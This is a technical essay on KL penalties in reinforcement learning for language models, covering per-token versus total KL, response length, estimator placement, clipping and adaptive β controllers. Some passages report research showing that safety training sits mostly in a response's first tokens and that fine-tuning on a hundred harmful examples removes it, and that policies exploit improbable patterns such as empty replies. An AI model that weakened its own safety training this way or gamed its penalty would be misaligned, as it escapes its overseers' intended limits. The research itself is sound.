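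These agents had a low true KL from the reference model, but their conversations were still bad. When GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts, it chose the 20-nat agents over the untrained model only 11.3% of the time. Cohen and colleagues point out that $e^{10}$ is about 22,000, and they doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, the agent was much further from the people whose text trained the model than from the model itself. A predictive model gives some probability to simple patterns that people would hardly ever produce, and reinforcement learning can find those patterns.

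When the researchers lengthened the conversation but kept the budget the same, the KL per token fell. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats, and more frequent with 20. The average fell because more of the conversation came after the switch, and the behaviour was no more normal. For this reason, Cohen and colleagues advise practitioners to think in terms of total KL. The evidence is limited to one artificial task, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10 (one of which they discarded), but the arithmetic behind it is general.

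### Where in a response the KL falls

Refusals are a familiar example of how a response's opening words can determine the rest. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat, and 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they forced the base model, which had no safety training, to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. The base model already continued a refusal safely, so safety training had little left to change after the first few words.

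Qi and colleagues also plotted the KL between the chat model and the base model at each position, and it was much higher over the first few tokens. They inferred that most of the KL from safety training comes from those tokens. The plot does not quite establish this, because the prefixes came from harmful answers written by another model. The chain rule needs prefixes sampled from the policy, and the chat model would almost never write those answers. The choice of answers affects the KL at every position except the first, which has no prefix.

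Another of their experiments did use the right prefixes. They fine-tuned the chat model on 100 harmful examples, sampled answers from the fine-tuned model, and measured its KL from the original chat model along those answers. The KL was again largest on the early tokens. Six gradient steps raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%.

*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern between a small model and a copy of itself with a safety instruction in its prompt. On the small model's own answers to 500 harmful prompts, the KL peaked within the first 10 tokens and decayed after about position 30. Words that open a compliant answer, such as "Sure" and "Here", had especially large values. The curve shows where the two models disagree, but it uses a symmetric KL, which mixes both directions, so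 adding up its values does not give the true KL.

Even when per-token KL peaks early in a response, the later tokens still add to the total. *EOPSA* (2026), on a related method of safety training, classifies the tokens where student and teacher diverge. The safety-critical classes make up 29.0% of these tokens and 48.3% of the KL. Safety-critical tokens therefore have a little over twice the KL of the others on average, but the others still account for more than half of the total. The paper describes these other tokens as stylistic noise. This kind of drift raises the total KL of long responses.

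The KL also does not always peak early in the response. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains models to reason about safety before they answer. On safety prompts, the KL from the base model stays high through the reasoning and the final answer, while on general prompts it remains very low. Presumably, training a model to reason before it refuses changes more of the response than the first sentence.

In reinforcement learning on mathematics, divergence was concentrated at fewer positions. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compares a 32-billion-parameter base model with two trained versions, on responses the trained versions wrote. Divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for the model trained with DAPO, which had no KL penalty, and at more than 98% for SimpleRL, a model trained with GRPO. On average, divergence was highest near the start and rose slightly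 at the end, which the team links to answer formatting and the decision to stop. Individual responses often had peaks in the middle too.

The few changed tokens account for most of the gain in accuracy. The team had the base model write solutions to competition problems, but drew the next token from SimpleRL where the two models disagreed strongly. Replacing about 4% of the tokens, or 38 per response, raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, which is SimpleRL's level. With the DAPO model, raising accuracy from 8% to over 44% took 280 replacements, just under 8% of tokens.

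These results use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which cannot exceed ln 2, so they show where the changes occur but not how much KL they add. If a policy always picks a token to which the reference model gives probability 0.1, the KL at that position is 2.3 nats and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.53. If the reference probability is 0.001, the KL triples to 6.9, while the Jensen–Shannon divergence rises only to 0.69.

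Most of the changes probably added little to the KL. Even where the two models diverged strongly, the trained model's most likely token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time. A token with a reference probability of 0.2 adds at most 1.6 nats. Choices as unlikely as the one-in-1,000 opening do occur, and the training method affects how often. *Rebellious Student* (2026) reports that its method made tokens with a base probability below 0.001 the most likely choice more than ten times as often as the comparison methods did.

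*Ignore the KL Penalty!* (Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud, 2025) tests a weaker penalty on the few tokens that decide the outcome. It uses a small GPT-2 model that had learned to add numbers of up to seven digits and was then trained further on eight-digit numbers. The paper calls a token critical if a mistake there almost always ruins the answer and the pre-trained model is unusually uncertain about it. Its penalty multiplies each log-ratio by a measure of the reference model's certainty, so departures are penalised less where that model is uncertain. The policy learned the longer sums much better than with the standard penalty, which kept pulling the critical tokens back towards their old probabilities. However, a weighted sum of this kind is not the true KL, and a policy can lower it by moving its drift to positions where the reference model is uncertain.

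### Separating length from content

Since the true KL can fall for several reasons, it helps to split it. A response determines its own length, so $\pi(y) = p_\pi(T)\,\pi(y\mid T)$, where $p_\pi(T)$ is the probability that the policy writes a response of length $T$. The reference model's probabilities factor in the same way. Take the logarithm of the ratio and average over the policy's responses:

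$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\pi(T)\,\big\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(T)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{T\sim p_\pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid T)\,\big\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid T)\big)\Big].$$

This is the chain rule again, applied to length and text instead of successive tokens. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) describes the general rule as comparing one variable first, then the other conditioned on it. Neither of the two resulting KL terms can be negative.

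In the stopping example, the terms are 0.20 and 0.98, the same as the KL from stopping and from content, because the invented models decide when to stop without regard to the words. In real models, stopping depends on the words. Suppose a reference model begins one response in ten with "Briefly", always finishes those within 100 tokens, and always runs past 100 tokens otherwise. A policy that begins every response with "Briefly" and then copies the reference model has a true KL of ln 10, or 2.3 nats. All of this KL is in the length term, because at any given length the two models write the same text. But it all arises at the first word, and the policy's EOS probability after every prefix is the same as the reference model's. A plot of KL by position would therefore show a change of opening, while the split shows a change of length, and both would be right.

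To use the split on a training run, an engineer needs the reference model's response lengths on the same prompts. The reference model is frozen, so one set of samples is enough for the whole run. The engineer then sorts both models' responses into narrow bands by length. Within a band, the summed log-ratio, including EOS, averaged over the policy's responses, equals the log of the band's frequency under the policy divided by its frequency under the reference model, plus the band's content KL. Subtracting the log frequency ratio from the average gives the content KL.

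The content KL at a fixed length shows whether the policy's writing has moved closer to the reference model's. The table below gives calculated figures for three changes to the policy from the stopping example.

| Change in the policy | True KL | KL per token (token mean) | Content KL of a 100-token response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.98 | 0.020 | 1.98 |
| Stops twice as often | 1.18 | 0.024 | 1.98 |
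| Halves its drift at every token | 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.99 |
| Replaces its drift with an opening that the reference model uses half the time | 0.69 | 0.007 | 0.69 |

Each change lowers the true KL, but stopping earlier leaves the 100-token response exactly as far from the reference model as before. The new opening and the smaller drift look alike in this table, but a plot of KL by position distinguishes them because the new opening puts all of the KL at the start.

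Pooling prompts can hide changes in length. If responses to easy questions get shorter and responses to hard ones get longer, the overall histogram may barely change. The length term computed from pooled lengths is therefore a lower bound on the average for individual prompts, and grouping lengths into wide bands understates it in the same way. If the reference samples contain no response in a band that the policy often uses, the estimated log-ratio for that band is infinite, and the engineer has to draw more samples or merge bands.

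### A controller that aims at a fixed KL

A fall in the true KL has a further effect if the training code adjusts β automatically. Ziegler and colleagues introduced their controller because runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended with quite different KLs. At each update the code computes

$$e = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}-\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right), \qquad \beta \leftarrow \beta\,(1+0.1\,e).$$

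Clipping replaces any value outside the range from −0.2 to 0.2 with the nearer limit. Ziegler and colleagues set the KL target at 6 nats for training on vivid description and 10 nats for positive sentiment. Every continuation had 24 tokens, so the 6-nat target was always 0.25 nats per token.

A KL target doesn't fix the drift per token if the policy can change its length. Suppose responses of 100 tokens carry 0.06 nats per token, so the KL equals the target of 6. If the policy then halves its length and keeps the same drift per token, the KL drops to 3, ignoring the small amount that stopping earlier adds. The relative error is −0.5, which clipping limits to −0.2, and β falls by 2%. β keeps falling by 2% per update while the KL stays below 4.8, and after 35 such updates it is about half its original value.

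The weaker penalty lets the policy drift further, until the summed KL is back at 6 nats. In a response of 50 tokens, that is 0.12 nats per token, twice as much as before. The controller has worked as designed, since the KL per response is on target and was measured accurately throughout. But an engineer who chose 6 nats because the text still read well at 0.06 nats per token now has a policy with twice that drift. If responses later return to 100 tokens with the same drift per token, their KL will be 12 nats, and the controller can raise β by only 2% per update.

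With a fixed β, shortening a response lowers the total penalty but leaves the penalty per nat unchanged, so this loop doesn't arise. According to Lambert, TRL's developers deleted their adaptive controller in a rewrite. Engineers who still want one could give it a per-token target, but then adding filler, rather than shortening, would lower the measured KL per token and cause the controller to reduce β.

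## Whether training credits the policy for stopping early

Stopping sooner can lower the true KL, but a policy learns to do so only if the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the model's parameters, reflects that reduction. The training code computes the gradient by differentiating a loss over responses the policy has already written, so it treats their tokens and lengths as constants. Whether length affects the update therefore depends on the KL estimator and on whether the estimate goes in the reward or the loss.

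### The two parts of the KL gradient

Tang and Munos derive the gradient of the true KL, which is the average of $\sum_u \ell_u$ over the policy's responses. A small change in the parameters changes the log-ratio of each response and also how often the policy writes it. The first effect averages to zero, because it equals the average of $\nabla\log\pi(y)$, and the probabilities of all responses must still sum to one. The second effect leaves

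$$\nabla\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\Big(\sum_u \ell_u\Big)\Big(\sum_t \nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid s_t)\Big)\Big].$$

Almost half of the products in this expression also average to zero. By the time the policy chooses token $t$, it has already written the earlier tokens, and the choice cannot change their log-ratios. Dropping those products gives

$$\nabla\mathrm{KL} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \ell_t\,\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid s_t)\Big]}_{\text{own-token part}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \Big(\sum_{u>t}\ell_u\Big)\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid s_t)\Big]}_{\text{later-token part}}.$$

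The own-token part is the gradient of the next-token KL at each prefix, with the prefixes held fixed. The later-token part measures how each token choice changes the total KL of the tokens after it, including by changing how many there are.

No tokens follow EOS, so the penalties after it sum to zero. After any other token, the expected sum is the KL divergence between the policy's and the reference model's continuations, which cannot be negative. The penalties on later tokens therefore favour EOS wherever the policy's continuation would diverge from the reference model's.

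In the stopping example from the previous section, both models start with a 0.01 probability of stopping at each step, and the policy's word choice adds 0.02 nats per token. An EOS token therefore has a log-ratio of zero, and no tokens follow it. Any other token adds 0.02 nats, and the tokens after it add another 1.98 on average, so 99% of the saving from stopping is in the later-token part. If word choice keeps adding 0.02 nats per token, the full gradient raises the stopping probability to about 0.03, where the true KL is lowest and responses average 34 tokens. The own-token part alone would raise it only to 0.0102, for an average of 98 tokens.

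The later-token part also credits a policy for an unlikely opening followed by ordinary text. The own-token part includes the KL that the opening adds, but not the later KL that it avoids.

None of this amounts to a permanent bonus for short responses, because the reward and KL gradients cancel at the exact solution.

### KL in the reward

With k1 in the reward, the code credits each token with its reward-to-go, the sum of rewards from that token to the end of the response. That sum includes the KL penalties from $\ell_t$ and all later log-ratios, so putting k1 in the reward gives both parts of the gradient. In the stopping example with β = 0.05, writing another token instead of EOS lowers the reward by 0.1 points on average. Some routines instead credit every token with the whole response's total. This gives the same gradient on average, but the estimates are noisier because the total includes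 penalties that the token could not affect.

Putting k3 in the reward to reduce noise changes the gradient, even though k3 has the same average value as k1. Shah and colleagues show that the gradient becomes the true KL gradient minus the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$ at each prefix. When the two models are close, both directions of KL have nearly the same gradient, so the subtraction cancels most of the own-token part but leaves the later-token part unchanged. In the stopping example, this raises the stopping probability from any starting value towards 1, because the remaining pull back to the reference model is too weak.

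### KL in the loss

With k1 in the loss, differentiating removes the reference model's log-probabilities and leaves $\nabla\log\pi(y)$, which averages to zero. The penalty therefore has the right value on average but no average effect on the policy. This assumes that the code sums the token values or divides them by a constant. If it divides each response's sum by its length, the average gradient becomes $\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[1/T]$, so minimising the loss makes responses longer, regardless of what the reference model would write.

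With k3 in the loss, as in GRPO, the coefficient $1-\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$ multiplies $\nabla\log\pi$ for each sampled token. At each prefix, the average of this product over sampled tokens is the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$, so minimizing the loss pulls the next-token distribution towards the reference model's. The gradient has no term for a token's effect on the penalties of later tokens. As Tang and Munos point out, the sum over positions is not even a partial gradient of a divergence between whole responses, because the prefixes are sampled from the policy rather than the reference model.

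In the stopping example, the average pull of k3 on the stopping decision is the policy's stopping probability minus the reference model's, however much the wording has drifted. If the policy stops with probability 0.02, k3 pulls that probability back towards the reference model's 0.01, even though the higher probability lowers the true KL by 0.80 nats.

The table gives calculated results for this example, with the drift held at 0.02 nats per token, no score, and sum aggregation.

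| Placement | Own-token part | Later-token part | Final stopping probability | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | yes | yes | 0.030 | 34 |
| k3 in the reward | mostly cancelled near the reference model | yes | rises towards 1 | falls towards 1 |
| k2 in the loss | yes | no | 0.0102 | 98 |
| k3 in the loss | uses the other direction of KL | no | 0.0100 | 100 |
| k1 in the loss | no | no | no average pull | no average pull |

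In the k2 row, training code that squares each token's log-ratio separately gets only the own-token part of the gradient. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that k2 in the loss has the same gradient as k1 in the reward, but the proof treats a whole response as a single action. Half the square of the summed log-ratio has the full gradient, because differentiating it multiplies the sum by $\nabla\log\pi(y)$.

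Liu and colleagues also warn that k3 in the loss only weakly restrains tokens the policy overuses, because its coefficient cannot exceed 1. Suppose the policy gives EOS a probability of 0.9 and the reference model gives it 0.001. A sampled EOS then has a coefficient of 6.8 under k2 but 1.0 under k3. The average pull on the stopping decision is similar, at 0.82 for k2 and 0.90 for k3. But 90% of k3's pull comes from the one draw in ten that is not EOS. A small batch may contain few such draws, in which case k3 does little to correct a policy that stops too early.

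### Dividing the KL by length

When k3 is in the loss, averaging it over a response's tokens weakens the pull towards the reference model on each token in long responses. If a policy inserts 400 tokens of filler into a 100-token response, the pull on each original token falls to a fifth of what it was.

The code treats $1/T$ as a constant, so training doesn't reinforce filler tokens for lowering the average KL. Each filler token has its own k3 term, which pulls its probability towards the reference model's. Once the two models assign the same next-token probabilities after a prefix, the k3 terms there have zero gradient, whatever the response's length. The logged KL can therefore fall as responses grow even if the KL term didn't cause the growth. The reward term may have caused it, particularly if the code divides that term by length too.

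A mean KL in the reward is different. If the code subtracts $\beta M(y)$ from the score and credits every token with the result, a padded response earns more than an unpadded one with the same score, and training makes it more likely. Setting the average gradient to zero gives

$$\pi(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{T(y)\,\big(r(y)-b\big)}{\beta}\right),$$

where the constant $b$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Any response that scores above $b$ gains probability exponentially with its length.

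Suppose the reference model writes answers of 50 and 500 tokens equally often, half the answers of each length are correct, a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and β is 0.05. With a summed KL penalty, the policy ends up writing short and long correct answers equally often. With a mean KL penalty, 72% of its answers are long. The policy trained on the mean has a lower mean KL than the one trained on the sum (0.0021 nats per token against 0.0076), but a higher true KL (0.80 nats against 0.69).

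Reward-to-go removes part of the incentive to lengthen a response. Lengthening also dilutes the KL penalties on tokens already written, but reward-to-go credits each token only with later penalties, so a token gets no credit for diluting the earlier ones. Tokens near the start still get credit for most of the dilution, because most of the diluted penalties come after them.

### Experiments on placement

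Tang and Munos tested these gradients on Llama 3.1 models with 7,500 competition problems from MATH, sampling four responses per gradient estimate. The first experiment rewarded an 8-billion-parameter model for matching the correct answer. At every β tested, the policy trained with k1 in the loss had the highest KL for a given reward. With β = 0.001, k3 in the loss and the correctly weighted k1 gradient gave similar curves of reward against KL. Tang and Munos suggest that the policy stayed so close to the reference model that the direction of the KL didn't matter.

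The second experiment distilled a 70-billion-parameter model into an 8-billion-parameter one, which starts much further from its target. Using k3 in the loss reduced the summed KL only slightly, while the own-token part of the correct gradient reduced it steadily. Adding the later-token part reduced it faster, and methods that lowered the noise, including reward-to-go, reduced it faster still.

This is the most direct evidence that the later-token part matters, since the two versions use the same direction of KL. It doesn't show how the policy lowered the summed KL faster. The 8B model could have learned to keep to text on which the models agree, or it could have written less.

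Shah and colleagues compared four configurations on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained each model on MATH with five responses per prompt, a limit of 1,024 tokens, and β from 0.05 to 1. They divided the loss by the number of tokens in the batch.

| Configuration | Result in training |
|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | stable |
| k3 in the loss | stable |
| k1 in the loss | unstable at several values of β |
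| k3 in the reward | partial or complete collapse at every β |

Of the two stable configurations, k1 in the reward gave better models than k3 in the loss. For Qwen with β = 0.05, the relative advantage averaged 6.21% on two sets of mathematics problems and 19.06% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. For Llama, it was 15.94% in mathematics and 3.65% in the sciences.

Shorter responses might explain part of this advantage. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, a policy that learned to finish sooner would have fewer answers cut off before the result. However, neither Tang and Munos nor Shah and colleagues report response lengths, even in their appendices. Shah and colleagues compared the two stable configurations at several checkpoints, but they measured $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$ and entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's output is. The KL was lower with k3 in the loss,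 and the entropy was lower with k1 in the reward. They concluded that neither explained the difference in performance. Their small test model with an exactly computable gradient cannot show the effect of length either, because it generates binary sequences of fixed length and so cannot stop early.

The study also put the same estimator in both the reward and the loss. For k3, the loss term adds back exactly what the reward term wrongly subtracts, so the combination has the full gradient. On Qwen with β = 0.1, this version and both versions of k1 with the full gradient outperformed k3 in the loss alone. The result supports the analysis of the gradient, but all three better configurations used the intended direction of KL and also penalized tokens for later divergence, while k3 in the loss alone did neither. A run with k2 applied token by token in the loss would separate these two effects,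 but the study excluded k2.

Liu and colleagues trained with k2 in the loss, on mathematics with β = 0.5 and fresh samples for every update, and examined response length. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, k3 gave shorter and more variable responses than k2 and let the policy drift further. If the code applied both estimators per token, neither credited the policy for ending early, so the shorter responses probably came from k3's looser constraint, which left the reward more influence over length. Both penalties lowered the average mathematics score, from 41.4 without KL to 29.6 with k2 and 31.4 with k3. With k1 in the loss the score was 41.8, as expected from a penalty that does not restrain the policy, although the KL in that run jumped late in training.

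Further evidence for using k2 on whole responses comes from diffusion language models, which fill in masked text in any order instead of from left to right. In *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, Ou, Han and colleagues (2025) squared an approximate log-ratio of the complete response. On Sudoku puzzles, training was stable with k2, but it collapsed with k1 and barely improved performance with k3. These models do not decide at each token whether to stop, so the result is evidence about stability but not about early stopping.

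### The case for leaving out later tokens

Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, derive the same two parts of the gradient and accept that only the full gradient matches the usual objective. They still recommend putting the KL penalty in the loss and leaving out the later-token part for models that write long chains of reasoning. They report that penalizing each token for all later divergence doesn't help when responses are long and rewards are reliable.

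One possible reason for leaving out later tokens is noise. In a 5,000-token response with an average KL of 0.01 nats per token, a single log-ratio is typically about 0.14 in magnitude. If the log-ratios vary independently, their sum varies by about 10 nats between responses, which makes it hard to tell what an early token contributed. Leaving out later tokens also removes the pressure to shorten reasoning just to reduce KL.

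The drawback is that the gradient then does not discourage choices that lead to high divergence later. Zhang and Ba's method raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on olympiad mathematics to 53.9%, compared with 50.8% for GRPO. But it also replaced the fixed reference model with a moving average of the policy and used a more exact KL estimator, so the comparison doesn't show how much the placement of the penalty contributed. The experiments of Shah and colleagues favour the full gradient, but their responses were at most 1,024 tokens long, so they don't test the long reasoning for which Zhang and Ba advise against it.

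### Training on another policy's responses

The derivation assumes that the policy being trained wrote the responses, which is rarely quite true in large systems. According to *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026), the machines that generate responses often run an older copy of the policy, and their software can assign slightly different probabilities than the training software does, even when the parameters are identical.

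To get the correct average gradient, the code has to multiply each response's contribution by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. This ratio is the product of the single-token ratios. If every token's probability is 1% higher under the current policy, the ratio for a 1,000-token response is about 21,000, so a few responses can dominate an update. Shah and colleagues note that implementations use single-token ratios instead when the KL is in the reward. Liu and colleagues find that implementations commonly omit the ratio when the KL is in the loss, and propose applying the same ratio and clipping to the KL term as to the reward term.

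Responses sampled from an older policy distort the credit for stopping in particular. If the older policy averaged 100 tokens and the current one would average 50, the reward-to-go after a token covers about twice as much text as the current policy would write. At the same drift per token, the reward-to-go therefore overstates how much stopping would reduce the KL penalty. When k1 is in the loss, the average gradient is no longer zero. Training then lowers the probability of whatever the older policy wrote, which moves the current policy away from the older one.

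This may be why Shah and colleagues found k1 in the loss even less stable on old responses. They trained Qwen3-4B on an arithmetic puzzle with β = 0.005 and sampling that lagged behind training by three different delays. Of all the runs, including those without a KL penalty, only those with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss remained stable. In a similar run with Qwen2.5-7B on MATH, k1 in the reward again gave the better final model on every evaluation, although its gradient was no longer exact.

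Zhang avoids the ratio by fitting the policy's log-ratios directly to the values they should have at the solution. The method measures KL from the policy that wrote the responses rather than from a fixed reference model, so it limits how much the policy changes in each round but not how far it drifts over a run.

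## What clipping negative token values does to the penalty

With k1 in the reward, training gets the full KL gradient, but many of the token values are negative, which looks like a bug because a distance can't be negative. Some training code therefore replaces every negative value with zero, including that of AlpacaFarm, an open-source platform for training models to follow instructions. Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023), in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, explain that clipping reduces the noise in the estimate but biases it. The bias is largest relative to the true KL while the policy is still close to the reference model, and in a summed penalty it builds up with every token.

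### Why correct sampling gives negative values

Next-token probabilities add up to one, so a policy can make some tokens more likely only by making others less likely, and it still samples those others now and then. Schulman puts the share of negative k1 values at half. (Sampling rules that override the policy's probabilities can also make the measured KL negative, as Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* warns, but that is a separate fault.)

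In a made-up example with two tokens, the reference model gives each token a probability of 0.5, and the policy gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The log-ratio is 0.182 for the first token and −0.223 for the second. Weighted by the policy's probabilities, the first token contributes 0.109 and the second −0.089, so the true KL is 0.020 nats. Clipping negative values to zero removes the −0.089, which raises the expected penalty to 0.109 nats.

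| Token value | First token | Second token | Average | Expected sum over 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.182 | −0.223 | 0.020 | 2.0 |
| k1 clipped at zero | 0.182 | 0 | 0.109 | 10.9 |
| Absolute value of k1 | 0.182 | 0.223 | 0.199 | 19.9 |
| k2 | 0.017 | 0.025 | 0.020 | 2.0 |
| k3 | 0.016 | 0.027 | 0.020 | 2.0 |

In general,

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(0,\ell_t)] = \mathrm{KL} + \mathbb{E}[\max(0,-\ell_t)],$$

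where KL is the next-token KL at that prefix. Clipping adds the average size of the negative values to the penalty, and taking absolute values adds twice that amount.

### The overcharge is largest when the drift is small

If the policy moves halfway back to the reference model, to probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, the true KL falls to a quarter of its earlier value, 0.005, but the clipped average only halves, to 0.052. The clipped average is now about ten times the true KL, compared with about five times before.

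The same pattern appears if the log-ratios are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Their mean, which is the true KL, must be σ²/2 because the ratio π_ref/π averages one under the policy. For small σ, the clipped average is about 0.4σ, so it shrinks in proportion to σ while the true KL shrinks in proportion to σ². The rows for σ = 0.1 and σ = 1 correspond to the two pairs of distributions on which Schulman tested the estimators.

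| σ | True KL per token | Clipped average | Overstatement from clipping | Overstatement from absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.042 | 8.5 times | 16 times |
| 0.2 | 0.020 | 0.090 | 4.5 times | 8 times |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 1.4 times | 1.8 times |
| 2 | 2 | 2.17 | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |

A smaller β can't correct for this overstatement, because its size changes as the policy drifts. A β chosen to offset the overstatement in the clipped penalty at σ = 0.1 is about six times too small at σ = 1.

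Clipping raises the expected penalty above the true KL by at most $1/e$, or about 0.37 nats, at each position in the response. Each vocabulary token that the policy gives a lower probability than the reference does adds $\pi\ln(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi)$ to this excess. That term is never more than $\pi_{\text{ref}}/e$, and the reference probabilities sum to one. The excess is minor when the true KL is 2 nats, but it can be much larger than a true KL of 0.005 nats.

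Log-ratios in real text are seldom normally distributed. In the Qwen comparisons of trained and base models, there was almost no divergence at most positions and a lot at a few. Clipping distorts the penalty much less in that case than when log-ratios are normal. Suppose that at one position the policy gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while the reference model gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The true KL is 1.76 nats and the clipped average is 1.98, only 12% higher. If the same 1.76 nats were spread over 100 tokens with normal log-ratios, the clipped sum would be 8.4.

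### What this does to length and structure

A clipped sum therefore favours a policy that concentrates its drift in a few tokens. If the policy always uses the one-in-1,000 opening from the earlier example and then copies the reference model, its penalty is still 6.9 nats after clipping. But clipping raises the penalty for a drift in word choice from 0.02 to 0.09 nats per token if the log-ratios are normally distributed. The opening then has the smaller penalty in any response longer than about 77 tokens, instead of 345.

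Clipping also favours shorter responses. In the earlier stopping example, the reference model stops with probability 0.01 at each step and the policy's word choice adds 0.02 nats per token. If the log-ratios are normally distributed, clipping raises the measured penalty from 1.98 to 8.9 nats at an average length of 100 tokens. The calculated figures below show how each total changes if the policy stops sooner.

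| Policy's stopping probability | Average length | True KL | Clipped sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.98 | 8.93 |
| 0.03 | 33 | 1.09 | 3.67 |
| 0.086 | 12 | 1.52 | 2.72 |

The clipped sum is lowest at a stopping probability of about 0.086. As the stopping probability rises from 0.03 to 0.086, responses get shorter and the policy moves away from the reference model, but the measured KL keeps falling. Averaging over tokens would remove most of this incentive to shorten responses, because the excess that clipping adds per token does not depend on response length, but the policy could again lower the penalty by adding filler.

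### A weaker pull on wording

When the code puts clipped values in the reward, the pull towards the reference model's wording gets weaker even though the penalty gets larger.

In the two-token example, the gradient of the true KL with respect to the policy's log-odds for the first token is 0.097. More than half of it comes from the negative values, which reward the policy for choosing the token it underuses. Clipping removes that reward and reduces the gradient to 0.044. It also makes the penalty on later tokens 5.4 times too large. Together, these changes make the policy's pressure to stop early about twelve times stronger relative to its pressure to change which tokens it chooses.

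Taking absolute values is worse, because it penalizes the underused token by 0.223 and the overused one by 0.182. The gradient is therefore −0.010, and training makes the underused token slightly rarer still.

Negative token values also keep a policy from stopping too early. With k1 in the reward, the stopping probability in the stopping example settles at 0.03. At that probability, each decision to continue has a log-ratio of ln(0.97/0.99), or −0.020, which offsets the 0.020 nats of drift in the wording. With clipping, each token before EOS adds a positive penalty on average, and the policy can avoid it only by stopping. If no score counteracts this, the stopping probability rises towards 1, as it does with k3 in the reward.

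When the clipped values are in the loss instead, differentiating them pushes down every overused token equally, however much the policy overuses it. On average, this is the gradient of the total variation distance between the next-token distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Absolute values give exactly twice that gradient. If the code sums the values, neither method rewards the policy for stopping early. But the push stays at nearly full strength as the policy approaches the reference model, so sampling noise can keep moving the policy back and forth past it.

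Sun and colleagues provide some evidence on clipping in the reward. They trained LLaMA 7B with low-rank adaptation, which freezes the model and trains a small set of added weights, here about 0.2% of the total. They ran each version of the penalty three times with β = 0.02, then computed the KL over the full vocabulary on 28,000 tokens. Plain k1 restrained this KL better than any alternative they tried, including the clipped version, even though clipping makes the penalty larger. One would expect this, because clipping weakens the penalty's pull on wording.

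In comparisons with OpenAI's text-davinci-003, judged by other language models, plain k1 won 46.7% of the time, the clipped penalty 47.5%, and no penalty 48.2%. The best win rates came at a KL of 0.05 to 0.12 nats per token. If the log-ratios were normally distributed, clipping would overstate a KL in that range by a factor of two to three.

Their lengths are less informative about clipping. The models' short biographies averaged 121 tokens before reinforcement learning, 171 after training with a KL penalty and 218 after training without one. Reward and length rose together in these runs, so the penalty plausibly limited the growth in length that the reward encouraged. But the biography results include only one version of the KL penalty, so we cannot use them to separate the effect of clipping from the effect of having a penalty.

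### Clipping the total instead of each token

Code can also sum the log-ratios first and clip only if the total is negative. For 100-token responses in the two-token example, the total averages 2.0 with a standard deviation of about 2.0, and it is negative about 18% of the time. Clipping those negative totals raises the average to about 2.2. Clipping each token's log-ratio raises it to 10.9, because negative values can no longer cancel positive ones within a response.

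The limit of 0.37 nats applies here too, but to the whole response, so the largest possible overestimate is the same for long and short responses. The overestimate is small once the true KL reaches a few nats. Clipping the average over a large batch would change even less, since that average is rarely negative if the sampling is correct. Clipping only the batch average keeps negative values off a KL plot without changing the training signal.

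### Non-negative values without the bias, and the tail of k3

Schulman's k3 avoids negative values without this bias. In the two-token example, the term it adds to the log-ratio is −0.167 for the overused token and +0.25 for the underused one. These terms average to zero when weighted by the policy's probabilities, whereas clipping only raises values and so raises the average.

The drawback of k3 is its heavy tail, which matters for length when the rare token is EOS. Suppose EOS is the token from the earlier example, with a probability of 0.001 under the policy and 0.5 under the reference model. Then k3 is about 493 when the policy stops and 0.19 when it continues, while the true KL at that prefix is 0.69 nats. A small sample will usually contain no EOS and give an average k3 less than a third of the true KL.

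The tail is worse if the code computes one ratio for the whole response, as Amini and colleagues did when they tested k3. Their reference model was a GPT-2 trained on film reviews, and their policy was a version of that model tuned to write positive ones. They drew 4,000 responses to each of 512 short prompts. With one response per estimate, averaged over the prompts, k1 gave 6.76 with a standard deviation of 0.16, while k3 gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. The largest ratios came from negative reviews, which the policy rarely wrote but which were quite likely under the reference model.

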